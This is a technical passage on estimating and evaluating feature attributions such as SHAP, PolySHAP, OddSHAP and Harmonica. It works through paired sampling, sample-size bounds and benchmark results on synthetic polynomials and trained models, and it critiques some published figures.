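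*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) writes the weights from the Faith-Shap fit in a simpler, rescaled form: a group of s features out of n gets a weight of 1/C(n − 2, s − 1). With 30 features, a single-feature group has a weight of 1, and a group of 15 has a weight of about 1 in 40 million. If step 2 draws groups in proportion to these weights, all draws count equally in the fit. Otherwise, step 4 divides each group's weight by its probability of being drawn. *PolySHAP* draws all group sizes equally often, because earlier work by Musco and Witter found this more accurate.

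On a first-order function, KernelSHAP needs very few evaluations because, as with LIME on f₁, any sample that determines the fit returns the exact contributions. The fit has n unknowns and the total fixes one of them, so KernelSHAP needs to draw only n − 1 suitable groups. With the two evaluations in step 1, that makes n + 1 evaluations, or 4 for f₁ and 31 for a first-order function of 30 features.

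Pair terms change this because a linear function can no longer match all the outputs, and the best fit depends on which groups are in the sample. The table shows what KernelSHAP returns for f₂ at (+1, +1, +1) when −1 stands for a removed feature. The true Shapley values are 1, −0.667 and 0.5.

| Groups drawn | Evaluations in total | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} | 4 | 1.067 | 0.019 | −0.252 |
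| {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 4 | 1.638 | −1.352 | 0.548 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2} | 6 | 0.766 | −0.282 | 0.350 |
| {1}, {2, 3}, {2}, {1, 3} | 6 | 1.000 | −0.667 | 0.500 |
| all six | 8 | 1.000 | −0.667 | 0.500 |

The first sample gives feature 3 the wrong sign, and the second gives feature 2 twice its true effect. The third and fourth samples are the same size, but only the fourth gives the exact values.

### Sampling each group with its complement

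The fourth sample pairs {1} with its complement, {2, 3}, and {2} with its complement, {1, 3}. Covert and Lee proposed this scheme, known as paired sampling, in 2021.

If kept features are coded as +1 and removed features as −1, moving from a group to its complement flips the sign of every variable. This reverses the sign of a linear term b·x, but a pair term c·x₁x₂ stays the same because its two sign changes cancel. Subtracting the two outputs and halving the result therefore leaves only the linear terms of a second-order function.

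For f₂, the output is 0.474 for {1} and −0.693 for {2, 3}. With a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the three linear coefficients, half the difference is

a₁ − a₂ − a₃ = (0.474 + 0.693)/2 = 0.583.

The full and empty groups are also complements, and they give

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = (0.240 + 0.593)/2 = 0.417.

Adding the two equations gives 2a₁ = 1, so a₁ is 0.5. The groups {2} and {1, 3} give a₂ = −0.333 in the same way, and a₃ = 0.25 follows from the total. Doubling these coefficients gives the Shapley values.

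KernelSHAP doesn't subtract any outputs explicitly, but least squares has the same effect. Let d be half the difference between the outputs of a group and its complement, and e their average. Because the coefficients must sum to a fixed total, the fitted function's two predictions always have the same average h, the midpoint between the outputs for the full and empty groups. If u is half the difference between the predictions, the two squared errors add up to

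(e + d − h − u)² + (e − d − h + u)² = 2(d − u)² + 2(e − h)².

Only u depends on the coefficients we are fitting, so e, which contains the pair terms, doesn't affect the result. A group and its complement also have the same weight, since the formula weights groups of s and n − s features equally.

Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for every second-order function once the sample contains n − 1 independent pairs. Counting the full and empty groups, this takes 2n evaluations, or 60 for 30 features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that the recovery is exact in *Shapley Values*. In one of their examples, paired sampling was also much more accurate than unpaired sampling, and 256 samples were enough for very accurate estimates.

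The result holds for any baseline, because changing the baseline doesn't raise the order of a coalition function. If we use the groups with one feature and their complements, it becomes a simple formula for the Shapley value of a second-order function:

φᵢ = ½ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(all) − v(all except i)].

This formula averages the effects of adding feature i first and adding it last. In the insulin example from the first section, signal C added 3 units when it came first and 1 when it came last, and its Shapley value was 2. For feature 1 of f₂ with a baseline of 0, the formula gives (0.500 + 0.240 + 0.226)/2 = 0.483, the value used for the published SHAP row.

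### Which terms still cause sampling error

Moving to the complement flips the sign of all three variables, so their product also changes sign and doesn't cancel. For f₃, with removed features set to −1, the Shapley values are 1.083, −0.583 and 0.583. If we draw {1} and {2} with their complements, KernelSHAP returns 1.25, −0.417 and 0.25. Getting the exact values requires the third pair too, which brings the total to all eight outputs.

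Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) generalise this to terms of any order in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split a coalition function into an odd part, which changes sign when we replace each coalition with its complement, and an even part, which doesn't. In ±1 coding, products of one, three or five variables are odd, and products of two or four are even. They show that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that paired sampling makes the regression fit the two parts separately.

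Efficiency and symmetry explain why even terms don't affect Shapley values. A product of four variables is 1 when all are +1 and also when all are −1, so removing everything doesn't change it. Its four Shapley values must sum to zero, and they are equal because the variables play the same role, so each is zero. A product of an odd number of variables changes from −1 to +1, and its variables share that change equally. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore

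φᵢ = 2 Σ f̂(S)/|S|, summed over the groups S that contain i and have an odd number of features,

where f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. For feature 1 of f₃ this gives 2(1/2 + 1/24) = 1.083.

Paired sampling helps only if we want the Shapley values. To recover the pair coefficients, we need the average of the two outputs in each pair, which contains the constant and the pair terms. With 30 features, there are 436 of these unknowns. Each pair of evaluations gives one equation for them, so we need 436 pairs, or 872 evaluations. Without pairing, 466 evaluations on suitable groups of features are enough to determine the constant, the 30 single-feature coefficients and the 435 pair coefficients of a second-order function.

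### PolySHAP

PolySHAP reduces sampling error by adding product terms to the fit. In step 4 it fits a polynomial in 0/1 coding with a coefficient cᵢ for each feature and c_T for each larger group T that the user includes. It then converts the coefficients into Shapley values by dividing each product term equally among its features:

φᵢ = cᵢ + Σ c_T/|T|, summed over the included groups T that contain i.

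The polynomial can match more of the variation in the outputs than a linear function can, so the remaining error is smaller and the estimates depend less on the choice of sample. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco show that if the polynomial includes all groups of up to k features, its coefficients estimate the order-k Faith-Shap values.

They also prove that the method is consistent, meaning that with all 2ⁿ outputs it returns the exact Shapley values, whichever product terms we include. This holds because least squares projects the outputs onto the functions that the fit can express. Projecting first onto a set of polynomials and then onto the linear functions within it gives the same result as projecting onto the linear functions directly. For example, z₁z₂z₃ from the previous section has second-order Faith-Shap values of 1/2 for each pair and −1/6 for each feature. Each feature belongs to two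 pairs, so the conversion gives −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3, the correct Shapley value, even though the fit had no third-order term.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco also show that ordinary KernelSHAP and second-order PolySHAP return identical Shapley values when both use the same paired samples and these determine the second-order fit. This holds for functions of any order. It implies Mayer and Wüthrich's exact recovery result, because second-order PolySHAP fits a second-order function perfectly. In their experiments, the results of third- and fourth-order PolySHAP also matched each other. They conjectured that the same is true of every odd order and the next even one, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues later proved it. Paired sampling keeps the extra terms, which are even, from affecting the Shapley values.

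The experiments covered 15 models and data sets with 8 to 101 features. They used 30 inputs for each and up to 20,000 evaluations per explanation. The table gives mean squared errors for four of the 15, all with paired sampling. Permutation sampling, the first method in the table, averages each feature's credit over randomly chosen orders of arrival.

| Method | Housing (8 features) | Real estate (15) | Film reviews (14) | Crime (101) |
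|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP, second-order PolySHAP | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.57 |
| Third- and fourth-order PolySHAP | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | – |

Third-order terms reduce the error by a factor of about 1,900 for the random forest on real estate data, but only by a quarter for the language model on film reviews. This is most likely because nearly all of the forest's odd part is of order three or lower, whereas the language model has substantial joint effects among five or more words.

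For the crime data, a full third-order fit would have 171,801 unknowns, far more than the 20,000 evaluations available. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco therefore include only some of the third-order terms when there are 60 or more features, and the improvements are smaller. Even with few features, fewer terms can work better, as on the film reviews, where a fit with half of the third-order terms had a lower error (5.3 × 10⁻⁵) than the fit with all of them.

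Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues go further by leaving out the even terms. With 30 features, a fit of order four has 31,930 terms, of which only 4,090 are odd. Their method, OddSHAP, fits boosted decision trees to the sampled outputs, uses them to find the largest odd terms, and runs a regression on those terms alone. With about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the best average rank on eight test problems. For the crime data, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for KernelSHAP when it sampled every group size equally often. *ShapleyOG* (2026) applies the same idea to Gaussian processes by restricting them to odd functions.

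These comparisons partly depend on the models being explained. One competitor, RegressionMSR, also fits boosted trees to the outputs, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco point out that this gives it an advantage on tabular data, where the models are made of trees. OddSHAP's search for large terms may benefit in the same way. But when trees can't represent the model, their Shapley values can differ from the model's even with unlimited evaluations. RegressionMSR adds a correction to avoid this error, and OddSHAP's final regression has the same purpose.

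### Low-degree and Harmonica

Low-degree and Harmonica estimate Fourier coefficients instead of Shapley values. Both first draw T random inputs, with each variable equally likely to be −1 or +1, and evaluate the function on them. The user chooses a set C of terms for the explanation, such as the constant, the single variables and all pairs.

For each term in C, Low-degree then averages the output times the term's value over the sample, as it did for f₁. Zhang and colleagues give a guarantee for this procedure. If the function's outputs lie between −B and B, and

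T ≥ (2B²/ε²) × ln(2|C|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated coefficient is within ε of the true one. Here |C| is the number of terms in C.

For f₂, the largest output is 1.593, at (+1, −1, +1), and a second-order explanation has 7 terms including the constant. Suppose that we want every coefficient to be within 0.05 of its true value with a probability of 95%. The guarantee then requires

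T ≥ (2 × 1.593²/0.05²) × ln(2 × 7/0.05) = 2,030 × 5.635 ≈ 11,400.

So the formula gives a sample size of about 11,400 random evaluations for a function that has only eight possible inputs. Evaluating the function once on each input gives all the coefficients exactly.

Part of the gap arises because the guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which covers every function with outputs between −B and B, including one that jumps between the two extremes. The outputs of f₂ are mostly much smaller than B in magnitude, with a root mean square of 0.715. If we use the actual variances and treat the averages as normally distributed, about 1,300 evaluations are enough.

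The rest comes from Low-degree not correcting for repeated inputs. In a random sample, some of the eight inputs appear more often than others, so different products no longer average exactly to zero, and each estimated coefficient includes errors from the other terms. These errors shrink only as 1/√T. A regression avoids them by accounting for the uneven counts. Harmonica without its penalty needs only seven different inputs for f₂, and collecting them takes 14 random draws on average.

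With its penalty, Harmonica chooses the coefficients α_S that minimise

Σ [ Σ α_S × (product of the xᵢ with i in S) − f(x) ]² + λ Σ |α_S|,

where the first sum runs over the sampled inputs and the other two over the terms in C. The penalty is helpful when C has many terms but only a few matter. Zhang and colleagues state that the number of samples needed is of the order of

(s²/ε) × log|C|,

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. Here s is the sum of the absolute values of all the function's Fourier coefficients, and the terms outside C may contribute a mean squared error of at most ε/4. The theorem calls ε the interpretation error, but the proof bounds the mean squared error. Because of the missing constants, we can't calculate a sample size for f₂ as we did for Low-degree. The proof is clearly not designed for such a small function, though. For a root mean squared error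 of 0.05, it allows for up to 4,060 important terms, and f₂ has six.

Both guarantees are more useful with many features. With 30 features and the same B, ε and δ, the number of terms rises from 7 to 466, but Low-degree's requirement rises only to about 20,000 evaluations, a tiny fraction of the billion possible inputs. This is because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. But small errors in 466 coefficients can add up. To guarantee an explanation error of 0.05 for the part of the function that C covers, each coefficient must be about 22 times more accurate, which requires about 9.3 million evaluations. Harmonica's bound already applies to the explanation error and still grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms.

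If the function has order two, 466 well-chosen inputs and a regression without a penalty are enough to recover it exactly. The guarantee that Fumagalli, Witter and Musco use for PolySHAP reflects this better than Low-degree's, which never ensures an exact result, however simple the function is. With enough samples, PolySHAP's weighted squared error is guaranteed to be at most 1 + ε times that of the best possible fit. If a perfect fit exists, that bound is zero, so the method must find it exactly.

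In their tests on neural networks, Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 samples for Harmonica, LIME and SHAP. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, second-order Harmonica took 225 seconds, LIME 1,499 and SHAP 1,235. Harmonica ran the altered inputs in parallel while the other two ran them one after another, so its shorter time doesn't mean that its calculations are simpler.

Sampling also matters when comparing interaction methods. Tsai and colleagues argue that Faith-Shap is efficient to estimate because it is the solution of a regression, and report that their experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Faith-Shap's need for sampling may be the main reason it did worse than Harmonica on real data. If so, its larger errors on real data are consistent with its perfect result on f₂, where every output was available.

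### Finding the right answer with many features

To measure sampling error, we need to know the exact values being estimated. With up to 16 features, researchers can evaluate the model on every group of features. For larger tabular problems, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco explain random forests, whose exact Shapley values the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate from the structure of the trees.

One of the synthetic data sets has 60 features and a target that depends on them linearly. KernelSHAP still has a mean squared error of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ on it. The method explains a forest trained on the data, and the forest only approximates the linear relationship, so this error isn't a failure on a first-order function.

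A polynomial with random coefficients avoids this complication. We choose some groups of features, give each group T a random coefficient m(T), and let the function add m(T) whenever all the features in T are present. Game theorists call each all-or-nothing function a unanimity game, and the weighted sum is known as a sum of unanimity models. The m(T) are the function's Möbius coefficients, so PolySHAP's conversion formula gives the exact Shapley values. With 50 terms, this takes at most 50 additions per feature, however many features there are.

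If no group has more than two features, paired KernelSHAP is exact after 2n evaluations, so the test cannot distinguish it from more elaborate methods. Differences can appear with a group of three features, because z₁z₂z₃ contains the odd third-order term x₁x₂x₃/8 in ±1 coding.

Some sampling schemes include all the features of a very large term far more often than others. Suppose one term joins 10 of 30 features. If we keep each feature with probability one half, as Harmonica and Low-degree do, 1 in 1,024 samples contains all ten. If we draw the sizes from 1 to 29 equally often, as in the PolySHAP experiments, about 1 in 16 does. With 500 samples, the first scheme would probably miss the term entirely, while the second would include it about 30 times. Missing it has little effect on how well Low-degree and Harmonica estimate their own targets, because each Fourier coefficient of the term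 is 1/1,024 of its Möbius coefficient, m(T). The term matters much more for Shapley values, since each of the ten features should receive a tenth of m(T).

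## Do results on polynomials carry over to trained models?

Results on polynomials carry over in part to trained models. SHAP's exact results for sums of single-feature terms hold up well on trained models built as such sums. In ordinary networks, many features can have large joint effects, and when they do, the ranking of methods depends on which inputs the test counts.

### Data from a known equation

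The most direct step from polynomials to trained models is to generate data from a known equation, train a model on the data, and explain the model. Amiri and colleagues (2020) proposed this design in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*. They wrote explanations as equations, generated three data sets from the equations, and used these to evaluate LIME.

A trained model may learn a different function from the polynomial that generated its data. Suppose the polynomial is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the two features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.99. A model that learns 2.4x₁ + 2.6x₂ predicts almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.06 when y has a standard deviation of 5. An attribution method that returns 2.4 and 2.6 describes this model correctly but fails a test that expects 2 and 3. A method that returns 2 and 3 passes the test even though it is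 wrong about the model. A mismatch with the known coefficients can therefore come from the model or the attribution method, and we cannot determine which from the model's accuracy.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, kept the generated data but took the correct answer from the trained model. Their library, XAI-Bench, draws features from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian in which every pair of features has correlation ρ, and computes labels from an equation. The linear equation gives d features the weights 0, 1, …, d − 1. The piecewise linear equation applies the weights in this order if the features sum to a positive number and in reverse order otherwise. Other equations add up step functions or curves of single features.

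Because the distribution is known, the library can compute the conditional averages behind the trained model's Shapley values, which we can only approximate with real data. It then correlates each method's attributions with these values. For a neural network trained on a sum of curves with ρ = 0.5, the correlations were 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME, 0.53 for MAPLE and 0.00 for random numbers. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates the conditional distribution instead of assuming that features are independent, had the highest correlation, 0.93.

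SHAPR's lead depends on how the correct attributions are defined. Liu and colleagues define them as Shapley values with conditional removal, which is what SHAPR estimates. As the wage example with age showed, conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If attributions were scored against the model's coefficients instead, SHAPR could do worse than SHAP even if it estimated the conditional Shapley values perfectly.

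The library also includes a score called faithfulness, which correlates the attributions with the change in output when each feature is removed on its own. On the linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. Scores generally fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% at ρ = 0.99.

At least part of this fall comes from the score itself. Removing feature i from a linear model changes the output by wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its expected value given the other features. If the features are independent, that expected value is xᵢ's mean, so the change matches the feature's centred contribution. At ρ = 0.99, the other features predict xᵢ almost perfectly and the small remaining difference is only weakly correlated with xᵢ, so even a method that returned every contribution exactly would score badly.

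### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations without needing to know the correct one. They turn each explanation back into a predictor and measure how well the predictor reproduces the model's output on unseen data. The predictor is a sum of one curve per feature, with no fitted coefficients apart from a constant.

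A partial dependence plot (PDP) is already a curve, showing the average prediction when we set one feature to a given value for everyone and leave the other features unchanged. SHAP gives separate values for each person, so Selbæk and Hammer sort people into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the SHAP values in each bin, and join the averages into a curve. They do the same for LIME after multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its mean.

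Some of their data come from an equation with a known share of pair terms. It combines an additive part, made of linear and curved terms, with

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆,

and a weight sets how much of the variance each part contributes. With independent features that average zero, the pair part leaves every partial dependence curve flat, so no sum of curves can reproduce it. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of any model. SHAP should then produce the same curves, because the half of each pair effect that it assigns to a feature averages out among people who share that feature's value. In practice its curves contain some extra noise from the binning.

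The experiments covered 13 real data sets, nine synthetic designs and four families of models. SHAP did slightly worse than PDP when features were independent, as expected from the theory, but did best on the real data, where features are correlated.

To see why, consider the model x₁x₂, where both features are standardised and Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. The partial dependence curves are flat and explain none of the variance. SHAP's value for feature 1 is (x₁x₂ − 0.6)/2. Among people with the same x₁, the average of x₂ is 0.6x₁, so the binned SHAP curve is 0.3(x₁² − 1). This curve and the matching one for feature 2 together explain 70% of the variance. The best possible pair of curves, 0.44(x² − 1) for each feature, explains 78%.

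SHAP's curves predict well here because people with a large positive x₁ tend to have a large positive x₂. But the model contains no squared terms, so the curves would mislead someone who reads them as a description of its formula. When features are correlated, a method that is better at reproducing a model's predictions on realistic data can be worse at recovering its coefficients.

Selbæk and Hammer also checked that the binning step alone does not produce good scores. They applied it to the model's own predictions, without any explanation, and it scored worse than every explanation method. They warn against predicting a new case by averaging the summed SHAP values of similar training cases. The efficiency property fixes those sums, so invented attributions with the same totals would give identical predictions.

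### Models with readable contributions

Another way to close the gap between equation and model is to explain models whose contributions are visible. Carmichael and Scheirer did this with 2,000 synthetic models and several trained ones. The synthetic models are not trained at all. Each is a random formula, such as

x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁,

with between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which the formula ignores, and some joint terms of two or three features. The trained models are sums of separate parts. In generalized additive models (GAMs) the parts are smooth curves or surfaces, and in the neural networks each part is a small network that sees only some of the features. After training, the output of each part is its contribution.

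Carmichael and Scheirer did not use gradients as the correct answer in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), an earlier version of the study, because a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. For example, the wage term 4x − 0.1x² has a slope of −1 at 25 years of experience but adds $37.50.

As the second section mentioned, Carmichael and Scheirer compare sums over groups of terms that share features. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, forms these groups in four steps:

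1. List the group of features in each term of the model and in each term of the explanation.
2. Connect a model term and an explanation term if they share a feature.
3. Put all terms that are connected, directly or through other terms, into one block.
4. If a block has the same terms on both sides, compare them one by one. Otherwise add up the contributions on each side and compare the totals.

Suppose that a model predicts weekly pay as

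rate × hours + 2 × hours + 5 × years of experience.

When an explanation gives one number per feature, the last term corresponds directly to one of those numbers. The first two terms both involve hours, so they are grouped and their total is compared with the sum of the explanation's numbers for rate and hours. For someone with a rate of 30 dollars and 40 hours, the two terms total 1,200 + 80 = 1,280 dollars. Any two numbers that sum to 1,280 get a perfect score.

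In f₂, the pair terms link all three features into a single block. SHAP's total of 0.240 at (+1, +1, +1) is correct, so SHAP would get a perfect score there, even though its surrogate misses seven of the eight outputs. To measure how closely the terms match, for each connection in step 2, Carmichael and Scheirer divide the number of features the two terms share by the number that appear in either term, then average within blocks and over blocks. This gives 0.83 for the pay model and 0.67 for f₂, where 1 is a perfect match. They also use only trained models with more than one block.

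This procedure favours SHAP. No two blocks share a feature, so the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each block. By linearity and efficiency, the SHAP values in a block sum to the block's output minus its average, and the conversion described in the second section adds the average back. If the calculations are exact and features are removed using the overall distribution, SHAP's error is zero, however complicated the joint effects within a block are. For SHAP, the test measures only sampling error and errors in the estimated averages.

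LIME has no such guarantee. The test multiplies its slope by the feature's value, which counts squared terms twice, as gradient times input does.

On the synthetic formulas, the error of all five explainers grew with the number of features, the number of joint terms and the order of those terms. SHAP was the most accurate. We would expect its error to grow because it relies on sampling, and a fixed number of evaluations covers a smaller share of the possible feature groups as features are added.

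However, each explainer's average covers only the formulas it could explain. After Carmichael and Scheirer discarded 16 formulas with invalid outputs, SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some attempts failed because altered inputs fell outside a formula's domain, such as a negative number under a logarithm, and others ran out of time or memory. LIME seems to improve as features are added because the high-dimensional formulas it could explain were simpler. SHAP's lead over LIME is probably larger than the averages show.

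One published example is hard to reconcile with SHAP's definition. For the formula above, the error in the sum of SHAP's contributions for x₁ and x₄ grows as one feature approaches zero. KernelSHAP constrains its values to sum to the correct total, so the way it divides that total among the features can't cause this error. The cause may be the ratio x₄/x₁, whose average does not converge if x₁ can get arbitrarily close to zero.

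The next table shows the average cosine distance between the true contributions and each explanation for the trained models. The Boston data contain house prices, COMPAS covers defendants' risk of reoffending, FICO covers the repayment of home equity loans, and MNIST contains handwritten digits, reduced here to 12 × 10 pixels.

| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
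| Boston | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston | neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

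SHAP's error is close to zero, as the argument above predicts, and is largest on MNIST, which has 120 features to sample from. SHAPR does worse than SHAP here but did better in XAI-Bench, where the correct answers are Shapley values with conditional removal rather than the contributions inside the model. On the synthetic formulas, the features are independent, so SHAP's and SHAPR's ways of removing features have the same correct answer. SHAPR's larger error there must therefore come from estimating distributions that SHAP assumes.

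Attribution errors can hide a model's use of racial data. The Boston data include a variable derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the variable's true contributions in the neural network with those each method reported, and divided the typical error by the interquartile range of the true contributions. The ratio was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.7 for SHAPR, 3.0 for LIME and 3.6 for MAPLE. MAPLE did not detect the effect at all, so a bank or court that relied on it to check such a model would have concluded that the model did not use the variable.

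### Text and image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary networks, where the features' true contributions can't be read off the model. They explained a convolutional network's predictions on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb, and those of a larger one, ResNet-101, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The features were words for SST-2, sentences for IMDb, and 16 patches for each photograph. They repeated the image test with the smaller ResNet-18.

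The table shows root mean squared explanation errors. Radius 1 covers the full input and all inputs that lack one feature. The outputs are probabilities, so an error of 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| Method | Order | IMDb, radius 1 | IMDb, all inputs | ResNet-101, radius 1 | ResNet-101, all inputs | ResNet-18, radius 1 | ResNet-18, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.242 | 0.326 | 0.228 | 0.258 |
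| SHAP | 1 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.312 | 0.103 | 0.238 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.178 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.210 | 0.124 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica | 2 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Harmonica | 3 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.132 |

Over all inputs, the second-order explanations are more accurate than the first-order ones, as they were for f₂. But on SST-2, LIME's error over all inputs was 0.132, lower than Faith-Shap's 0.162 and Shapley-Taylor's 0.164.

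Harmonica's results roughly show how well low-order polynomials describe these networks. On IMDb, its third-order surrogate is off by at least 0.1 on only 5% of inputs, so the network's response to missing sentences is close to a low-order polynomial. On ResNet-101, it is off by that much on 50% of inputs. Some of this error comes from estimation, because a third-order explanation of 16 patches has 697 coefficients, which Harmonica estimated from 2,000 samples with a penalty. The rest comes from joint effects of four or more patches, which f₁, f₂ and f₃ do not contain.

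The answer also depends on what replaces a missing patch. Second-order Harmonica had an error of 0.130 over all inputs when the replacement was the average pixel value. Its error was 0.023 when the replacement came from a blurred copy of the photograph, compared with 0.048 for SHAP. A blurred patch still carries some information, so the output probably changes less and there is less to explain.

### Which inputs the error counts

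Harmonica's advantage in explanation error over all inputs is partly built into the comparison. Harmonica minimises squared error on inputs in which each feature is kept or removed at random, and the explanation error is the square root of the mean squared error over that same distribution. Apart from sampling error and the penalty, no other surrogate of the same order can beat Harmonica on this measure for any network.

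Radius 1 is a more independent test. With 16 patches, only 17 of the 65,536 possible inputs lack at most one patch, so a random sample of 2,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing any of them. Harmonica's surrogate therefore has to extrapolate to nearly all of these 17 inputs. SHAP, by contrast, matches the model's output on the full input exactly and heavily weights inputs near it.

At radius 1, SHAP has the lowest error on the image networks ResNet-18 and VGG16, although it has no pair terms. On VGG16, its error is 0.104 and third-order Harmonica's is 0.129. Harmonica has the lowest error at radius 1 on both sets of film reviews, where the scoring does not favour it, so the review results are better evidence for Harmonica than the results over all inputs.

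Zhang and colleagues suspect that Faith-Shap did worse than Harmonica mainly because of sampling. Sampling must contribute something, but the ranking can be explained without it. Even with every output available, Faith-Shap would give different weights to the inputs and would shift the values of higher-order terms onto pairs and single features, as it did in the second-order explanation of f₃, so its error over all inputs could at best equal Harmonica's.

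We could separate the two causes by evaluating all 65,536 inputs for a few photographs, each divided into 16 patches, and calculating Faith-Shap exactly. Zhang and colleagues did a related check on Low-degree, which estimates the same coefficients as Harmonica. When they raised its sample size from 2,000 to 10,000 on SST-2, its error gradually approached Harmonica's, so sampling clearly caused a large part of Low-degree's error.

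The paper claims that Harmonica-anchor, a variant that fits several surrogates to different regions of the inputs, has an error up to 31.8 times lower than Integrated Gradients on ImageNet at radius 1. The correct factor is 5.4, because the published errors are 0.0430 for the variant with nine surrogates and 0.2322 for Integrated Gradients. The factor of 31.8 comes from the comparison with Integrated Hessians, which has an error of 1.3681.

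### The published truthful gaps

Zhang and colleagues also report truthful gaps for all terms up to order three. Faith-Shap, which was exact on all three test polynomials, has the worst result on IMDb:

| Method | IMDb | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, second order | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Harmonica, third order | 0.174 | 0.246 |
| LIME | 5.343 | 0.738 |
| SHAP | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 7.005 | 0.474 |
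| Faith-Shap | 15.528 | 0.430 |

These numbers do not fit the definition of the truthful gap, which is the mean squared error minus the part that no surrogate of the given kind could avoid. The gap therefore can't exceed the mean squared error. For Faith-Shap on IMDb, squaring the explanation error of 0.0744 gives a mean squared error of about 0.0055, and the published gap is roughly 2,800 times larger. This conversion is approximate because the published errors are averages over many reviews, but every method in the table has a gap well above its squared error.

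The rankings by error and by gap also conflict. The unavoidable part of the error is the same for all methods, so the surrogate with the smaller mean squared error must also have the smaller gap. On IMDb, Faith-Shap has a smaller explanation error than SHAP but a much larger published gap. On ImageNet, second-order Harmonica has a smaller error than Faith-Shap but a larger gap.

Faith-Shap's truthful gap of 15.528 is probably caused by a formula in the paper's appendix. The truthful gap is the sum of the squared coefficient errors, but the appendix uses the square of their sum. If ten coefficients are each off by 0.1, the correct result is 0.1, but the formula gives 1 if all ten are too high and 0 if five are too high and five too low. With thousands of coefficients, the formula can inflate the result by a factor of thousands or hide large errors that cancel. The gap is therefore not good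 evidence that Faith-Shap fails on real networks. Its explanation errors are more reliable, and over all inputs they fall between those of SHAP and Harmonica.

### What attributions can reveal about a flexible model

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what attributions can reveal about complex models in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose we want to use a feature's attribution alone to decide whether a small increase in that feature would raise the output for a particular person. A decision rule has two success rates, which are how often it is right when the output would rise and how often it is right when the output would not. Random guessing gives rates that sum to 1. If the attribution method is efficient and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and the model can be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks, no rule can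 guarantee a sum above 1.

The idea behind the proof is simple with only one feature. Suppose a model predicts a wage of 3x dollars for a person with x years of experience, and the average experience is 8 years. For a person with 10 years, SHAP attributes 30 − 24 = 6 dollars to experience. A second model could also predict 30 dollars at 10 years, but with wages that fall as experience rises from 9 to 11 years. We can choose its predictions outside this range so that the average is again 24 dollars, and SHAP then returns 6 dollars for this model as well. The attribution depends only on the prediction at 10 years and the average prediction, and these don't determine the slope at 10 years.

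A linear model doesn't have this problem because its form doesn't allow such changes. If we know that the model is bx plus a constant, an attribution of 6 dollars at a distance of 2 years from the average means that b = 3.

Even when the degree is low, however, a single SHAP value may not determine the model's slope. Suppose that the model may also contain a squared term, bx + cx², and that experience has a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of 4. The average of x² is then 8² + 4² = 80, and the SHAP value at 10 years is 2b + 20c. This equals 6 dollars both for b = 3 and c = 0 and for b = 13 and c = −1, but the slope at 10 years is 3 in the first model and −7 in the second. A second SHAP value, at 12 years, distinguishes the models because it is 12 for the first and −12 for the second.

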